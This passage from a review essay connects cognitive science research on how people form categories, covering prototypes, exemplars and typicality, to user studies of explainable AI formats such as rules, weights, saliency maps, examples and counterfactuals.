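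This result can't show that explainers prefer one feature to several, because the rule about feet, which used only one feature, was also the rule that covered everything. The explainers preferred a rule without exceptions. For Medin and colleagues' ten animals, such a rule needs all four features: an animal belongs to the first group if at least three of its four features are 1. A rule based on any single feature gets two animals wrong.

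In 2013 Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder showed that instructing people to explain can make learning worse when the tempting pattern has exceptions. Participants learned to classify vehicles in one experiment and people in another. A broad pattern covered most of the cases, and learners could get the rest right only by attending to what was distinctive about each one. Participants told to explain kept applying the pattern to cases it didn't fit, and learned the exceptions more slowly than those who didn't have to explain.

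These two findings suggest that an explanation should name one feature only when the model's decisions always follow that feature. A reader who learns that the lender with five criteria approved someone "because of the steady job" has a rule with many exceptions. Explaining further decisions to a colleague may then strengthen the rule in the reader's mind and make the exceptions harder to learn. A company that asks its staff to write down why they think the system made each decision runs the same risk. The exercise could help them find a rule that covers every decision if there is one simple enough to find, but otherwise it could make them surer of a rule with exceptions. Whether such users notice the model's errors is a separate question.

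The parallel is imperfect because Williams and Lombrozo's learners produced their own explanations, while a reader of an AI explanation is given one. Being given an explanation might reduce the urge to generalize, or it might keep the reader from looking for a better rule. An easy precaution would be to state how often the named feature gives the model's answer, as in "steady job, which matches 22 of 32 decisions". The reader would then know that there are exceptions, but not which applicants they are.

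## Studies of everyday words and natural images

Developers usually label a classifier's outputs with words its users have known since childhood, such as "bird" and "truck". Participants in the experiments above had no prior experience with glorps or lorifens, but a user who reads "bird" has seen thousands of birds and talked about them for years. Researchers who study everyday categories give up the control that invented items allow in order to study the concepts people will use to understand an explanation.

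### Listing the features of vehicles and fruit

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested Wittgenstein's idea on six common categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They chose 20 members of each, from good examples to poor ones, so the vehicles ranged from a car to an elevator. Each of 400 psychology students listed the features of six things, one from each category, and had a minute and a half per thing. Two judges crossed out clearly false features. If a feature listed for one member was obviously true of another, they added it to the other member's list too.

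Four of the six categories had only one feature that all 20 members shared, and the other two had none. Three of those four features, such as "you eat it" for fruit, were also true of many things outside the category.

To measure family resemblance, Rosch and Mervis gave each feature a weight equal to the number of category members that have it. A member's score is the sum of the weights of its features. One of their later experiments used strings of letters as category members, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

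JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF, QBLFS

The letter J occurs in one string, X in two, P in three, H in four and M in five, so JXPHM scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. PHMQB scores 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 21. No letter occurs in all six strings.

For the everyday words, the rank correlations between these scores and typicality ratings from an earlier study ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Replacing the counts with their logarithms, so that each additional member adds less to a feature's weight, made almost no difference.

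Pictures of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps gave similar results, with correlations from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. These narrower categories have many features that all their members share, so members can differ in typicality even when they have features in common. More typical chairs and cars also shared fewer features with members of rival categories, such as stools and buses.

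Rosch and Mervis used letter strings so they could vary family resemblance while holding everything else constant. Students learned to tell six strings with the structure above from six others that shared no letters with them. Each student had a different set of letters, in scrambled order.

| Strings in the same position as | Score | Average mistakes while learning | Response time after learning | Typicality rank (6 is best) |
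|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHMQB, HMQBL | 21 | 2.8 | 560 ms | 5.0 |
| XPHMQ, MQBLF | 19 | 4.4 | 617 ms | 3.4 |
| JXPHM, QBLFS | 15 | 5.5 | 692 ms | 2.1 |

Every string in this category contains at least one of the letters M and Q, and no string in the other category contains either, so a learner could have classified every string correctly by looking for those two letters. Students still learned the central strings sooner and judged them better examples.

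When Rosch and Mervis told people about the feature lists, most insisted that the members of each category must have many features in common, even if they couldn't name one without a counterexample. This may be because people think of the most typical members, which share many more features than the least typical. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 features in common, while the five least typical had two. For fruit the numbers were 16 and zero. To someone thinking of typical vehicles, "because it has wheels" will sound like a complete explanation until the classifier has to label a vehicle without wheels, such as a blimp, a horse or an elevator.

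### Borderline members

People are sometimes unsure whether a thing belongs to a category, which typicality ratings alone don't show. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students for yes-or-no answers about 540 pairs, such as "apple–fruit", and asked them again a few weeks later. Another 24 students rated typicality. People agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends. According to a passage quoted in *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, people changed their answers between sessions 22% of the time for intermediate items, such as whether an olive is a fruit, and less than 3% of the time for the best examples and clear non-members. Carelessness wouldn't explain this difference, because it would have affected the easy items too.

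James Hampton found the same kind of continuum in 1979, with no gap in people's judgments between members and non-members. According to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, people only just accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and seaweed as a vegetable, and only just excluded sponges and tomatoes.

Two decades later, Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, went back to McCloskey and Glucksberg's data to ask how well typicality predicts membership. He used 482 of the pairs and corrected for differences between the category lists. His equation was

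z = −2.91 + 0.57T

Here T is the corrected typicality on a ten-point scale, and the normal curve converts z into the proportion of people who say yes. A typicality of 3 gives about 12% yes answers, 5 gives 48%, 7 gives 86% and 9 gives 99%. The equation accounts for about 86% of the variation in people's answers. Obvious cases improve the fit, but the correlation was still 0.85 for the 324 pairs on which between 5% and 95% of people said yes.

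Thirty-six pairs of item and category were far from the curve relating typicality to yes answers. Among candidates for "fish" with typicality ratings between 5 and 6, the proportion of yes answers ranged from 20% to 90%. Whales, porpoises and seals got fewer yes answers as fish than their typicality predicted, and tomatoes and olives got more as fruit. Hampton attributes some of the exceptions to unfamiliarity, since people give low typicality ratings to things they barely know, such as lampreys. Others reflect association, as when people rate "fever" fairly typical of diseases without thinking that it is one. Whales and tomatoes are harder for a simple similarity theory to explain, because people seem to give more weight to a thing's underlying nature when they decide whether it belongs to a category than when they rate how typical it is.

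People could still have definitions but know them imperfectly, as Smith and Medin suggested. Even so, a user who isn't sure whether an olive is a fruit can't treat the classifier's answer as an error, and may agree with its answer a month later.

### The odd number objection

In *What some concepts might not be* (1983), Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman showed that typicality ratings prove little by themselves. They asked people to rate examples of categories that have exact definitions. People did so readily and rated 3 as a better odd number than 447, even though both numbers fit the definition equally well.

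They proposed that a concept may have two parts: a core, which contains the definition and is used to settle questions of logic, and an identification procedure, which uses handy clues to recognize likely members. For example, a grandmother is defined as the mother of a parent, but people recognize likely grandmothers by clues such as grey hair.

Like the triangles, odd numbers show that graded ratings prove neither graded membership nor the absence of a definition. But the main evidence that furniture lacks a definition is the feature lists, in which almost no feature applied to all 20 members, and Armstrong and colleagues' ratings don't affect that evidence. Odd numbers also don't explain the changed answers, because someone who knows what "odd" means doesn't call 447 odd one month and even the next. Rosch and Mervis had already said that family resemblance could shape typicality whether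 or not a category had formal criteria.

The two-part account fits the whale and tomato examples, since the core could override the clues. Hampton points out that a single set of features would also fit them, if people weighted the features differently for the two tasks. The membership judgments therefore don't show which explanation is correct.

Some categories that affect people's lives do have strict definitions. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, recalls serving on a London jury and learning from the judge what counts as receiving stolen goods. Three conditions are each necessary and together sufficient: the accused had the property, somebody had already stolen it, and the accused knew that. Hampton adds that the same word may have a strict meaning for lawyers or scientists and a looser one in conversation. If a program applies a strict rule like this, an explanation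 should state the whole rule and use its terms in the strict sense, because readers will otherwise assume the everyday meaning.

### Beliefs about which features count

Nobody in the feature-listing study wrote that a chair weighs less than a tonne or that it can't hear, although both are true. In 1985 Murphy and Medin used this kind of observation in a general argument against explaining categories by similarity. A plum and a lawnmower have endless properties in common, since both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on. Similarity therefore explains nothing unless something determines which features count and how much. On the theory-based view, causal beliefs determine this.

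Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, found that the weight of a feature can depend on an object's other features. People judged small spoons to be more typical than large ones, but among wooden spoons they judged the large ones more typical. No fixed set of weights can produce this pattern. If being small adds two points to a spoon's typicality whether the spoon is metal or wooden, small wooden spoons should also be more typical than large ones. People evidently connect wood with size, perhaps because they think of wooden spoons as tools for stirring pots. An exemplar theorist could reply that most of the wooden spoons people remember are large, which would give the same result without any belief about stirring.

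That reply works less well for another of Medin and Shoben's findings. People think being curved is more important for a boomerang than for a banana, although nearly all the boomerangs and bananas they have seen are curved. Counting features would give the curve about the same weight in both. A belief that the curve helps a boomerang fly would explain the difference.

Context also changes typicality. Medin and Shoben describe an experiment in which people read a sentence about ducks faster after reading that Mary saw "the bird swimming" than after reading that she looked at a bird on a telephone wire. In another experiment, American students rated typicality differently when asked to take the point of view of a French person, a housewife or a businessperson. A robin may therefore be a good prototype to show someone who uses a classifier in a garden, but not someone who uses it on a lake.

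Hampton answers that similarity has always covered more than visual resemblance. The features that people listed for Rosch and Mervis included functions as well as parts, and a prototype can include parentage and internal organs. This defence is reasonable, but Hampton concedes much of Murphy and Medin's point by making it. If a prototype includes whatever people believe to be relevant, their beliefs determine its features, and the similarity calculation only adds them up.

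### Hidden essences

In 1989 Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed that people believe in essences, a view they called psychological essentialism. On this view, people think that something inside a tiger makes it a tiger and gives it its stripes, even if they don't know what it is. Their concept of a tiger contains a placeholder for that essence.

Some evidence comes from a story by Lance Rips in which toxic waste turns a bird into something like an insect. In a second version, the same change is a normal stage of the creature's growth. Hampton reports that people given the second version judged the young, bird-like form to be more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. The creature looked the same in both stories, so its appearance can't explain why the judgments differed.

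Hampton has several doubts about the experiment. Each participant judged similarity, typicality and category membership together, and may have felt that three identical answers would look odd. Participants who heard about the accident could give only one classification for the whole creature, so they could not say that it had changed from a bird into an insect. They also often disagreed with one another.

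His own results showed the opposite. He described an animal with two zebra parents that had been raised on a special diet and now looked and behaved just like a horse, with a plain brown coat. Only a third of people said it was really a zebra. Only a third said that a fruit from an orange tree was really an orange if special growing conditions had made it look and taste like a lemon. Perhaps some participants thought that diet can change an animal's species, or weren't thinking about species at all. Barbara Malt found that when people decide whether to call a liquid "water", they consider where it comes from and what people use it for, as well as its chemistry.

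The classical theory would hold if people categorized by essences, since an essence would be a defining feature. But people who can't name an essence can't check for it, so they have to rely on visible features such as stripes and manes. Belief in essences is therefore better evidence of what people expect of categories than of how they categorize. It may explain why people find it natural for a category to have one real reason behind it, and so why a one-feature explanation satisfies them. In the zebra case, two-thirds of people would agree with a classifier that saw only a photograph and labelled it "horse".

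### Categories made for a purpose

Children, pets and family heirlooms seem to form a category only when people must decide what to save from a burning house. Lawrence Barsalou called such groups ad hoc categories in 1983. According to an entry on them in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people assemble these categories to reach a goal. The ones they use frequently become established in memory, such as "things to pack in a suitcase" and perhaps "food".

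These categories have typicality gradients as strong as those for birds or furniture, but family resemblance doesn't predict them. A member seems more typical the closer it comes to an ideal, meaning the feature that would serve the goal best, and the more often people encounter it as a member of the category. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories. People think a food is a better example the closer it gets to zero, even though hardly any food gets there. If typicality came from resemblance to the other members, and the foods a dieter eats averaged 100 calories a portion, the best example would have about 100 calories.

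Later research found that ideals affect ordinary categories too. People consider a vegetable more typical if it is nutritious, as well as if it resembles other vegetables. Family resemblance mattered mainly for categories of natural and manufactured objects, such as mammals and tools, and much less for social categories or types of consumer product.

Many categories that companies automate, such as "spam" or "good credit risk", are more like "diet foods" than "birds". Somebody devised them for a purpose, and their members may have little else in common. If a designer explains such a category with a prototype made by averaging its members, users may find the prototype a mediocre example. Showing them the ideal would better match their sense of what is typical, but could mislead them about how good a case must be to qualify.

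### Ten thousand photographs

Feature lists can't be made for every photograph a classifier might receive. In *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) used computer vision to describe images instead, which let them compare prototype and exemplar models on 10,000 images. They recruited 2,570 people online, who each sorted 200 of these small photographs into ten categories: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. This produced 511,400 judgments, or about 50 for each image. People agreed about most of the images. When they didn't, they usually confused cats with dogs, deer with horses, or cars with trucks.

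Both models need each image as a list of numbers. Battleday and colleagues tried five kinds of list: the raw pixels, a hand-designed description of local detail, the output of a network trained without labels, and the internal activity of two networks trained to classify 50,000 other labelled images. The choice of list affected the results far more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. The models predicted people's judgments well only when they used lists from the two networks trained with labels.

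With each kind of list, prototype models did about as well as exemplar models. This was unexpected, because exemplar models had often done better in laboratory studies and the one here could use 1,000 stored images per category. The most flexible prototype model was slightly better than the exemplar model at predicting people's second most common answer, but the comparison was uneven. That prototype model had a separate set of feature weights for each category, while the exemplar model had one set for all ten. A simpler prototype model with a single set of weights also performed comparably.

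Battleday and colleagues used simulations to find out why the laboratory results didn't carry over. When categories had complicated boundaries and items had few dimensions, exemplar models increasingly outperformed prototype models as the number of examples grew. With many dimensions and many examples, the two performed equally well. Prototype models can draw only simple boundaries, but extra dimensions give them more ways to place those boundaries.

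The two-signature form from earlier shows how this can happen. Its two prototypes were identical, so they couldn't distinguish flagged forms from the others. Suppose each form also has a third number, which is 1 if exactly one person has signed and 0 otherwise. The flagged forms become 101 and 011, with an average of (1/2, 1/2, 1). The others become 000 and 110, with an average of (1/2, 1/2, 0). The nearest prototype now gives the right answer for all four forms, but only because the third number is already 1 for every flagged form and 0 for every other form.

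The same may be true of the photographs. The two successful networks were trained to arrange images so that simple boundaries would separate the classes, which already favours prototypes. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that prototype models also did about as well as exemplar models when both used raw pixels or hand-designed descriptions. This only partly answers the objection, because neither model predicted people's choices well from those inputs, and a tie between two poor predictions isn't much evidence for either theory.

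Disagreement about these photographs also differs from disagreement about olives, because the original images were only 32 pixels wide and people often couldn't see what was in them. An animal in a blurred photograph may get 30 votes for "cat" and 20 for "dog", but it is still one or the other, and a sharper photograph would show which. Looking more closely at an olive wouldn't resolve disagreement about how to classify it. The votes therefore measure how uncertain people are about an image, so they are weak evidence that membership in "cat" comes in degrees.

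### Rocks compared with photographs

Robert Nosofsky and colleagues also used natural images in their work on rocks, where an exemplar model predicted people's accuracy and confusions. Differences between the studies may explain the contrast. Nosofsky's participants learned the rock categories during the experiment, so the researchers knew which examples each person had seen, whereas Battleday and colleagues had to use 1,000 photographs per category as a stand-in for a lifetime of seeing cats and trucks. Battleday and colleagues also point out that rocks are a narrower set of images that can be described with fewer dimensions.

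The descriptions also came from different sources. One way to describe rocks is to ask people how similar pairs of them are and work out dimensions from the answers. This captures what people notice, but the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching about 50 million for 10,000 photographs. Battleday and colleagues expect the two approaches to give increasingly similar results as images become more varied, but they haven't tested this.

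Both findings could apply to the same person. A user who knows birds well may judge photographs much as a prototype model predicts. But that user has seen only a few of the classifier's decisions, so they are still learning the category "photographs this classifier labels 'bird'", like someone learning to tell rocks apart.

### What typicality leaves open about the process

It is tempting to read the success of the family resemblance score as proof that people compare things with a summary. The score can, however, be calculated without one. JXPHM shares five letters with itself and 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 with the other strings, for a total of 15. PHMQB shares 3, 4, 5, 4, 3 and 2 letters with the six strings in order, for a total of 21. These are the same scores as before, and they always will be, because both methods count the same matches:

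sum of the weights of an item's features = sum of the features it shares with each member

The left side needs only a summary of how common each feature is, as in prototype theory. The right side compares the item with every stored member, as in exemplar theory. The correlation of 0.94 therefore applies to both sides. Exemplar models normally give extra weight to close matches, so their predictions differ somewhat from this simple sum, but detecting the difference requires specially designed items like those in the 5-4 task. Rosch and Mervis said explicitly that they were describing how categories are structured, not offering "a processing model".

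They also acknowledged that separate features might be "an analytic myth", since the same feature can look different on different objects. Their lists contain what students could put into words in 90 seconds, so the lists are closer to how people describe a bird than to how they recognize one.

Group totals don't show whether individuals are unsure or disagree with each other. If 60% of people call a rug furniture, everyone may be slightly inclined to say yes, or 60% may be certain that it is and 40% certain that it isn't. Only asking the same person repeatedly can distinguish these cases. McCloskey and Glucksberg did this, but the 50 or so judgments of each photograph all came from different people. The distinction matters for oversight because people who are unsure need different help from people who disagree. An explanation might settle the doubts of someone who is unsure, while two people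 who are certain of opposite answers may each think the same explanation supports them.

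## User studies that compare kinds of explanation

The studies below directly test whether explanations help people. Most use forward simulation, comparing how well people predict a model's output after seeing different kinds of explanation. Others ask people to change a case until the model's answer changes, or to make the decision themselves with the model's advice. A result on one task may not hold for another, because good advice can improve people's decisions even if they predict the model poorly.

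### Rules and weights

Earlier comparisons had produced conflicting results on whether people understand a model better from rules or from weights. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tried to find out why by studying how readers use each. They trained one neural network to rate wines and another to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, each using six features. They called the answers "Type 1" and "Type 2" to make prior knowledge less useful.

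The rules formed a small decision tree. One path through the wine tree classified a wine as Type 2 if its alcohol was above 11, its vinegar taint was below 0.56, and its sulphates were above 0.5. The weights were one number per feature. A reader multiplied each feature's value by its weight, added the results, and chose Type 2 if the total was positive.

First, 24 students thought aloud while using both formats, weights and rules, and Rawshan and colleagues identified seven strategies. With weights, some students did approximate sums and skipped features that looked too small to matter. Others ignored the numbers, remembered only which features favoured which type, and judged by how high each value looked. With rules, students followed the tree from the top. The other four strategies were for changing one feature to reverse the answer. Students worked the sum backwards, changed an influential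 feature until the answer seemed to reverse, moved a feature across one of the tree's thresholds, or repeated a change they had made before.

In the main study, 340 people each made 40 predictions and then 40 changes, for a total of 27,200 trials (the paper reports 27,600). Another 300 people failed a comprehension test, so the results describe only about half of those who tried to take part. Each participant saw explanations made of rules, weights or a mixture of both, but only on some trials. The explanations matched the networks' decisions in 90% of cases.

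For mushrooms, people who could see the rules as a tree predicted 78.7% of the network's answers, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. Weights worked better for wine, but only in some conditions. When the explanation was hidden, people who had learned from weights got 72.3% right, compared with 63.9% for people who had learned from rules. People were also more successful at changing the network's answer about a wine with weights (43.6%) than with rules (26.8%). But Rawshan and colleagues report no significant advantage for weights in predicting wine decisions while the explanation was visible.

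Rules were hard to remember. Hiding the tree cut accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine, while hiding the weights made no significant difference.

Two things besides the format could explain the mushroom result. The mushroom features combined less linearly, which suits a tree, and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller, with two fewer endpoints. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, because simplifying the explanations had no significant effect elsewhere in the study.

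### A model of the reader

Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of a reader, called CoXAM, that chooses among the seven strategies by weighing accuracy against time:

V = U − γT

Here U is the chance that a strategy succeeds, T is the time it takes, and γ is how much the reader minds spending time. The model also accounts for forgetting. To use a hidden tree, a reader must recall a feature, a threshold and a branch at each level, then the label at the end. A tree with three levels therefore requires ten recalls. If each one succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole path would succeed only about 60% of the time. A reader who goes by general impressions of the weights doesn't need to remember the exact numbers.

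In simulations of the wine task, judging by impressions was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 48.1% for approximate arithmetic, because the large values made the sums difficult. In the mushroom task, arithmetic was more accurate, at 62.7% against 52.8%. When both formats were available, the model usually selected the tree, even for wine, where judging by impressions was slightly more accurate. Following the tree took an estimated 9.1 seconds instead of 11.1.

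CoXAM's average accuracy across 12 conditions correlated at 0.91 with people's, but its fit to individual answers was more modest. Rawshan and colleagues measured this fit with the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the answers people chose. Random guessing would score 27.7 on 40 two-way choices, and CoXAM scored between 18.9 and 21.5. A program that applied the tree with occasional mistakes scored 26.8 on wine, hardly better than guessing. On mushrooms it scored 21.7, close to CoXAM's 20.7, and it fitted better than CoXAM after a penalty for the number of adjustable settings. People with the mushroom tree may therefore have done little more than follow it imperfectly.

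### Adding up scores or remembering cases

*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), the same team's second study, examined explanations of single decisions. One group saw feature attributions, with a bar for each feature pointing towards one answer or the other. Another group saw only how important each feature was, without the direction, and a third saw no explanation. The 335 participants predicted the answers of models that used five features to predict income, forest type or wine quality. They practised on ten cases with feedback, then took tests both with the explanation visible and with it hidden. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that people predicted correctly.

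| Explanation | Income | Forest type | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores, visible | 85.8 | 94.7 | 83.8 |
| Unsigned scores, visible | 80.1 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
| Signed scores, hidden during the test | 79.7 | 56.6 | 66.7 |
| Unsigned scores, hidden during the test | 73.7 | 58.6 | 69.1 |
| None at any time | 68.4 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

Signed scores come close to giving away the answer, so the first row is weaker evidence for feature attribution than it looks. A reader can add up the bars, repeating the last step of the model's calculation, without knowing why any bar points the way it does. On forest type, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 56.6% without the bars, slightly below that of people who had never had an explanation. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that training with explanations produced lasting learning, but their significance tests support this in only one of the six comparisons, for people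 who had trained on wine with unsigned scores.

Twenty students had thought aloud beforehand. Without an explanation, they picked only a few features that seemed to matter and tried to learn which values went with which answer. Of those with unsigned scores, some recalled earlier cases that resembled the new one on its most important features, and others guessed each feature's direction and added up the scores. A few ignored the wine's actual values and looked for patterns in the scores, such as alcohol being more important than vinegar taint. Everyone with signed scores added them up.

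Rawshan and colleagues modelled the remembering strategies with an exemplar rule that includes forgetting. The similarity between a new case and a remembered one is

S = e^(−αd) / √t

where d is their distance on the features the person attends to, α is sensitivity to differences, and t is the time since the person saw the old case. A case from four times as long ago counts half as much, and the oldest drop out of memory altogether. The model then adds up the similarities for each answer, as the generalized context model does. In the fitted models, people attended to an average of two or three of the five features.

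The group averages again matched well, with a correlation of 0.988 between simulated and human accuracy. The individual fits are weaker evidence because each used only 18 answers and had several adjustable settings. CoAX had the best negative log-likelihood in every condition, but with a penalty for those settings, its average scores were 26.0 for no explanation, 25.8 for unsigned scores and 25.7 for signed scores, where lower is better. Random guessing, which has no settings, would score about 25.0. For signed scores, a small neural network (21.3) and a nearest-neighbour program (22.3) also did better than CoAX.

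These results don't favour exemplar theory over prototype theory either, because Rawshan and colleagues didn't fit a prototype model. But the students' comments show that the same people used different strategies with different formats. When given signed numbers, readers who might otherwise have compared cases added the numbers instead.

### Comparing an explanation with one's own

Saliency maps, the usual form of feature attribution for photographs, highlight the pixels that most influenced the classifier. They give the reader no numbers to add up. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed that readers first expect the classifier to agree with them, then ask which label they themselves would have justified by highlighting the same areas.

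Suppose a classifier must choose between "bird" and "tree" for a photograph of a robin on a branch. The theory gives the reader's belief after seeing the map as

P(label | map) ∝ P(label) · e^(−λ(1 − sim))

P(label) is the reader's belief before seeing the map, λ sets how quickly the effect of similarity falls off, and sim is the similarity between the classifier's map and the one the reader would draw for that label. If mᵢ and rᵢ are the values of pixel i in the two maps, then

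sim = Σ mᵢrᵢ / √(Σ mᵢ² · Σ rᵢ²)

Two maps that highlight the same pixels in the same proportions have a similarity of 1, and maps that don't overlap have a similarity of 0.

Suppose the reader is 75% sure that the classifier will choose "bird", but the map highlights mostly the branch. The map's similarity might be 0.3 to the reader's map for "bird" and 0.8 to the reader's map for "tree". If λ is 4, the map is e^(−2), or about 0.14, times as likely under "bird" as under "tree", so the reader's confidence in "bird" drops to 29%.

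Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, 59 of which the classifier had mislabelled. In one experiment, 41 people saw no map and guessed which of two labels the classifier had chosen, while 46 others made the same guess with a map. Separate groups outlined the regions they considered important for each label, and the researchers averaged these drawings to estimate the map a reader would draw.

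When predicting the classifier's label without maps, people chose the correct label for the photograph 73% of the time, as they would if they expected the classifier to label photographs as they did. Maps raised their prediction accuracy by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when it was right. The overall gain was 8 points, partly because the classifier was wrong so often, but maps made predictions worse for 33 of the 89 images. If the two effects stayed the same and the classifier were right nine times out of ten, maps would lower prediction accuracy by about 1 point on average.

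The theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's across images. Some of this correlation comes from the guesses people made without maps, which the theory takes as its starting point. In a stricter test, the full theory predicted held-out images better than those guesses alone. It also beat versions that measured similarity pixel by pixel or dropped the rule that the effect of a map weakens steadily as similarity falls.

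Prototype and exemplar models also use the exponential rule, but here people compare explanations instead of birds. Yang and colleagues used an average drawing for convenience, so their success doesn't show that each reader has an average in mind. The theory explains how a natural-looking explanation can mislead. If the map covers a robin's wings, where a person would also point, the reader will become more confident that the classifier calls it a bird, regardless of how the classifier uses those pixels.

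### Examples and feature scores

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked half of their 26 participants to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other half to guess a person's profession from an online biography. Participants first judged 16 cases alone, and later judged them again with a model's answer and an explanation. For eight cases the explanation was scores or coloured highlights for each feature, and for the other eight it was the two most similar cases from the training data. The model alone would have scored 62.5%.

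| Help | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model's answer with feature scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Model's answer with two examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

When people were shown examples, they did better than they did alone and better than the model did alone. Their gain over working alone was significant for professions and marginal for income. The study was small, and Chen and colleagues call its statistics exploratory.

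The examples made the biggest difference when the model was wrong. In the income task, when both the model and the person's first answer were wrong, people corrected themselves in 1 of 25 cases with feature scores and 6 of 21 with examples. When the model was right and the person's first answer was wrong, feature scores helped slightly more than examples on both tasks.

The examples also contained more information than the feature scores, so this result isn't clear support for exemplar theory. For each similar case, the examples showed both the model's answer and the true answer. When the model had misjudged both similar cases, people had good reason to distrust it, which no feature score could have shown. The layouts also differed. One participant complained that the coloured words made them "think less", and another skimmed the highlights instead of reading the biography.

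Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which examples did worse than feature scores at helping people decide when to rely on a model. Chen and colleagues suggest that such results may conflict because the studies used different kinds of examples and tasks.

In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label photographs as baseball. After a first set of 20 photographs, one group also saw the four images closest to each photograph in the classifier's feature space. By the third set, this group predicted an average of 14.3 of 20 answers correctly, compared with 12.8 for people who saw only the photograph.

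That difference is reliable, but the images raised people's scores barely above what a very simple rule would achieve. The classifier was right on 14 of every 20 photographs, so someone who always expected it to be right would have scored 14 without looking at any neighbours. People did better when more of the neighbours matched the classifier's answer, and Glasgow and colleagues had deliberately chosen many photographs whose neighbours belonged to the other class.

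People who saw the neighbours also became worse at labelling the photographs themselves. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.4% in the second set and 93.4% in the third, while the other group stayed at about 98%. Seeing what the classifier treated as similar apparently affected how people saw the photographs.

### Categorical and continuous features

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) ran an experiment with the drink-driving app that Keane and Smyth had used as an illustration. Their 127 participants predicted whether the app would judge someone over the limit, based on units of alcohol, weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had eaten. After each of 40 practice cases, one group read a single-feature explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". Another read a counterfactual, such as that John would have been under the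 limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A third group read only the verdict. Everyone then predicted another 40 cases without help.

Across both phases, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with single-feature explanations and 59.0% with the verdict alone. Only the difference between counterfactuals and the verdict alone was significant. Single-feature explanations therefore brought no clear improvement, at least when the app combined five features. Counterfactuals also named one feature, but they included what the verdict would have been if its value were different.

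The kind of feature mattered more. Each question was about one feature, and people were most accurate on the two categorical features, gender and whether the stomach was full or empty. They also improved on these two between practice and test, but not on units, weight or time. The pattern was the same whichever explanation they had read, so experience with the cases is a likelier cause of the improvement than the explanations.

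Warren and colleagues suggest that a feature may be hard because it has many possible values. Drinking time had 60 different values and weight had 36, while each categorical feature had two. People also did better on units, which are continuous but had fewer values than time or weight. A participant soon sees both values of "stomach" several times, but may never see the same drinking time twice and has to guess where the boundary falls.

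The laboratory findings on categories may apply less well to decisions based on numerical features, because the glorps, amoebas and five-feature applicants all had features with two values. Learning "high income" as a feature is easier than learning what a model does with an income of $41,300.

### Liking an explanation and predicting from it

Warren and colleagues also measured satisfaction and trust. People rated their satisfaction out of 40, giving counterfactuals 27.8, the verdict with no explanation 25.9 and single-feature explanations 22.8. Trust followed the same order. Counterfactuals were clearly more satisfying than single-feature explanations, though they did not improve prediction significantly more. Single-feature explanations also scored no better than no explanation, which is some evidence against the view that people naturally want one defining reason.

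Ratings and performance can differ more than this. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app for choosing insulin doses. Rules that contrasted the app's advice with an alternative made people feel they understood the app better, but neither these rules nor examples helped them predict its advice. People in all groups also tended to follow incorrect advice.

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025), participants read scenarios about decisions such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis and rated six styles of explanation. One style gave all the causes. Three contrasted the person with someone who had the opposite result, with their own past, or with a hypothetical change, and two compared them with people who had the same result. Preferences depended on the decision, the reader and how much effort the explanation took, and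 contrasts were not in general the most popular or the easiest to understand. Ahn and Alikhani measured what people thought of the explanations, so their results can't show which style would help someone predict the next decision.

Researchers who study examples can also easily mistake perceived similarity for understanding. Chen's participants judged for themselves whether the examples resembled the case. One rejected an example because, at the person's age, the difference between an associate's and a bachelor's degree could matter. This participant was judging which features count for income, whereas the program had chosen the examples by a fixed measure of distance that took no account of careers.

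An example can therefore seem similar to the reader but be distant in the model, or the reverse. Even an example that is close in both senses may get a different answer from the case it is meant to explain, as three of the five closest neighbours of the lender's applicant 11100 did. To separate these possibilities, a study would need to ask people how similar the example is, whether they like it, and what answer they expect from the model.

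### Whether prototypes help

None of these experiments gave people a prototype of a whole class, but Chen and colleagues cite several earlier studies that used representative examples of the class a model had predicted. According to their summary, the examples helped people detect the model's errors, usually because people noticed that the case didn't resemble the examples. This is some support for using prototypes to warn people of errors, but it doesn't show that prototypes help people predict a model's ordinary decisions.

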